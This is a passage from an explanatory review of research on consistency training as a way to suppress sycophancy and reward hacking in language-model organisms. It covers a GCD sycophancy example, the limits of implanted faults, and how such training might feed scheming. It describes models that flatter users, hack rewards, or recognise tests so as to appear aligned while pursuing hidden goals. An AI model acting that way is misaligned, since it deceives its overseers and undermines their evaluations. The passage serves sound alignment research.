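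The explanation works less well for BCT and ACT on sycophancy. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt comes from a user who thinks it is 14. The clean prompt gives the model no opinion to agree with. Unless the organism had become bad at arithmetic, it should correctly answer 7, and BCT should teach it to give the mistaken user the same answer.

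Differences in the training procedure are another possible cause. Irpan and colleagues took ACT's targets from a frozen copy of the original model, whereas the organisms' targets seem to have been recomputed at every training step and so could have drifted. The two example prompts also share almost no wording at the end, where ACT compares activations. If the low MMLU scores are accurate, general damage to the models could explain much of the increase in sycophancy.

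### Implanted faults and scheming

Africa and Mani acknowledge that their model organisms may not be good stand-ins for naturally misaligned models. A fault that comes from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one that develops during a model's main training, in which case these experiments would overstate how well consistency training suppresses reward hacking. The experiments also tested sycophancy on only one kind of arithmetic problem, and language models judged many of the responses.

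They did not test scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while pretending to share its developers' aims. They expect scheming to be coherent and goal-directed, so under their theory consistency training would strengthen it. But that prediction depends on the distinction between stable and brittle faults, and the evidence for that distinction is still weak.

Pres and colleagues describe another way consistency training might contribute to scheming. A model that has to behave consistently across many contexts, and to describe its own behaviour accurately, may learn a general picture of what it is and how people treat it, because this is an efficient way to do both. That picture could help the model recognise when it is being trained or tested, and a misaligned model could use this to appear aligned. But they add that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report its deceptive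 intentions.

AISI's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* lists as an open problem whether consistency training can correct a model that starts out misaligned. It adds that nobody knows whether consistency on any fixed-size set of problems ensures consistency in general.
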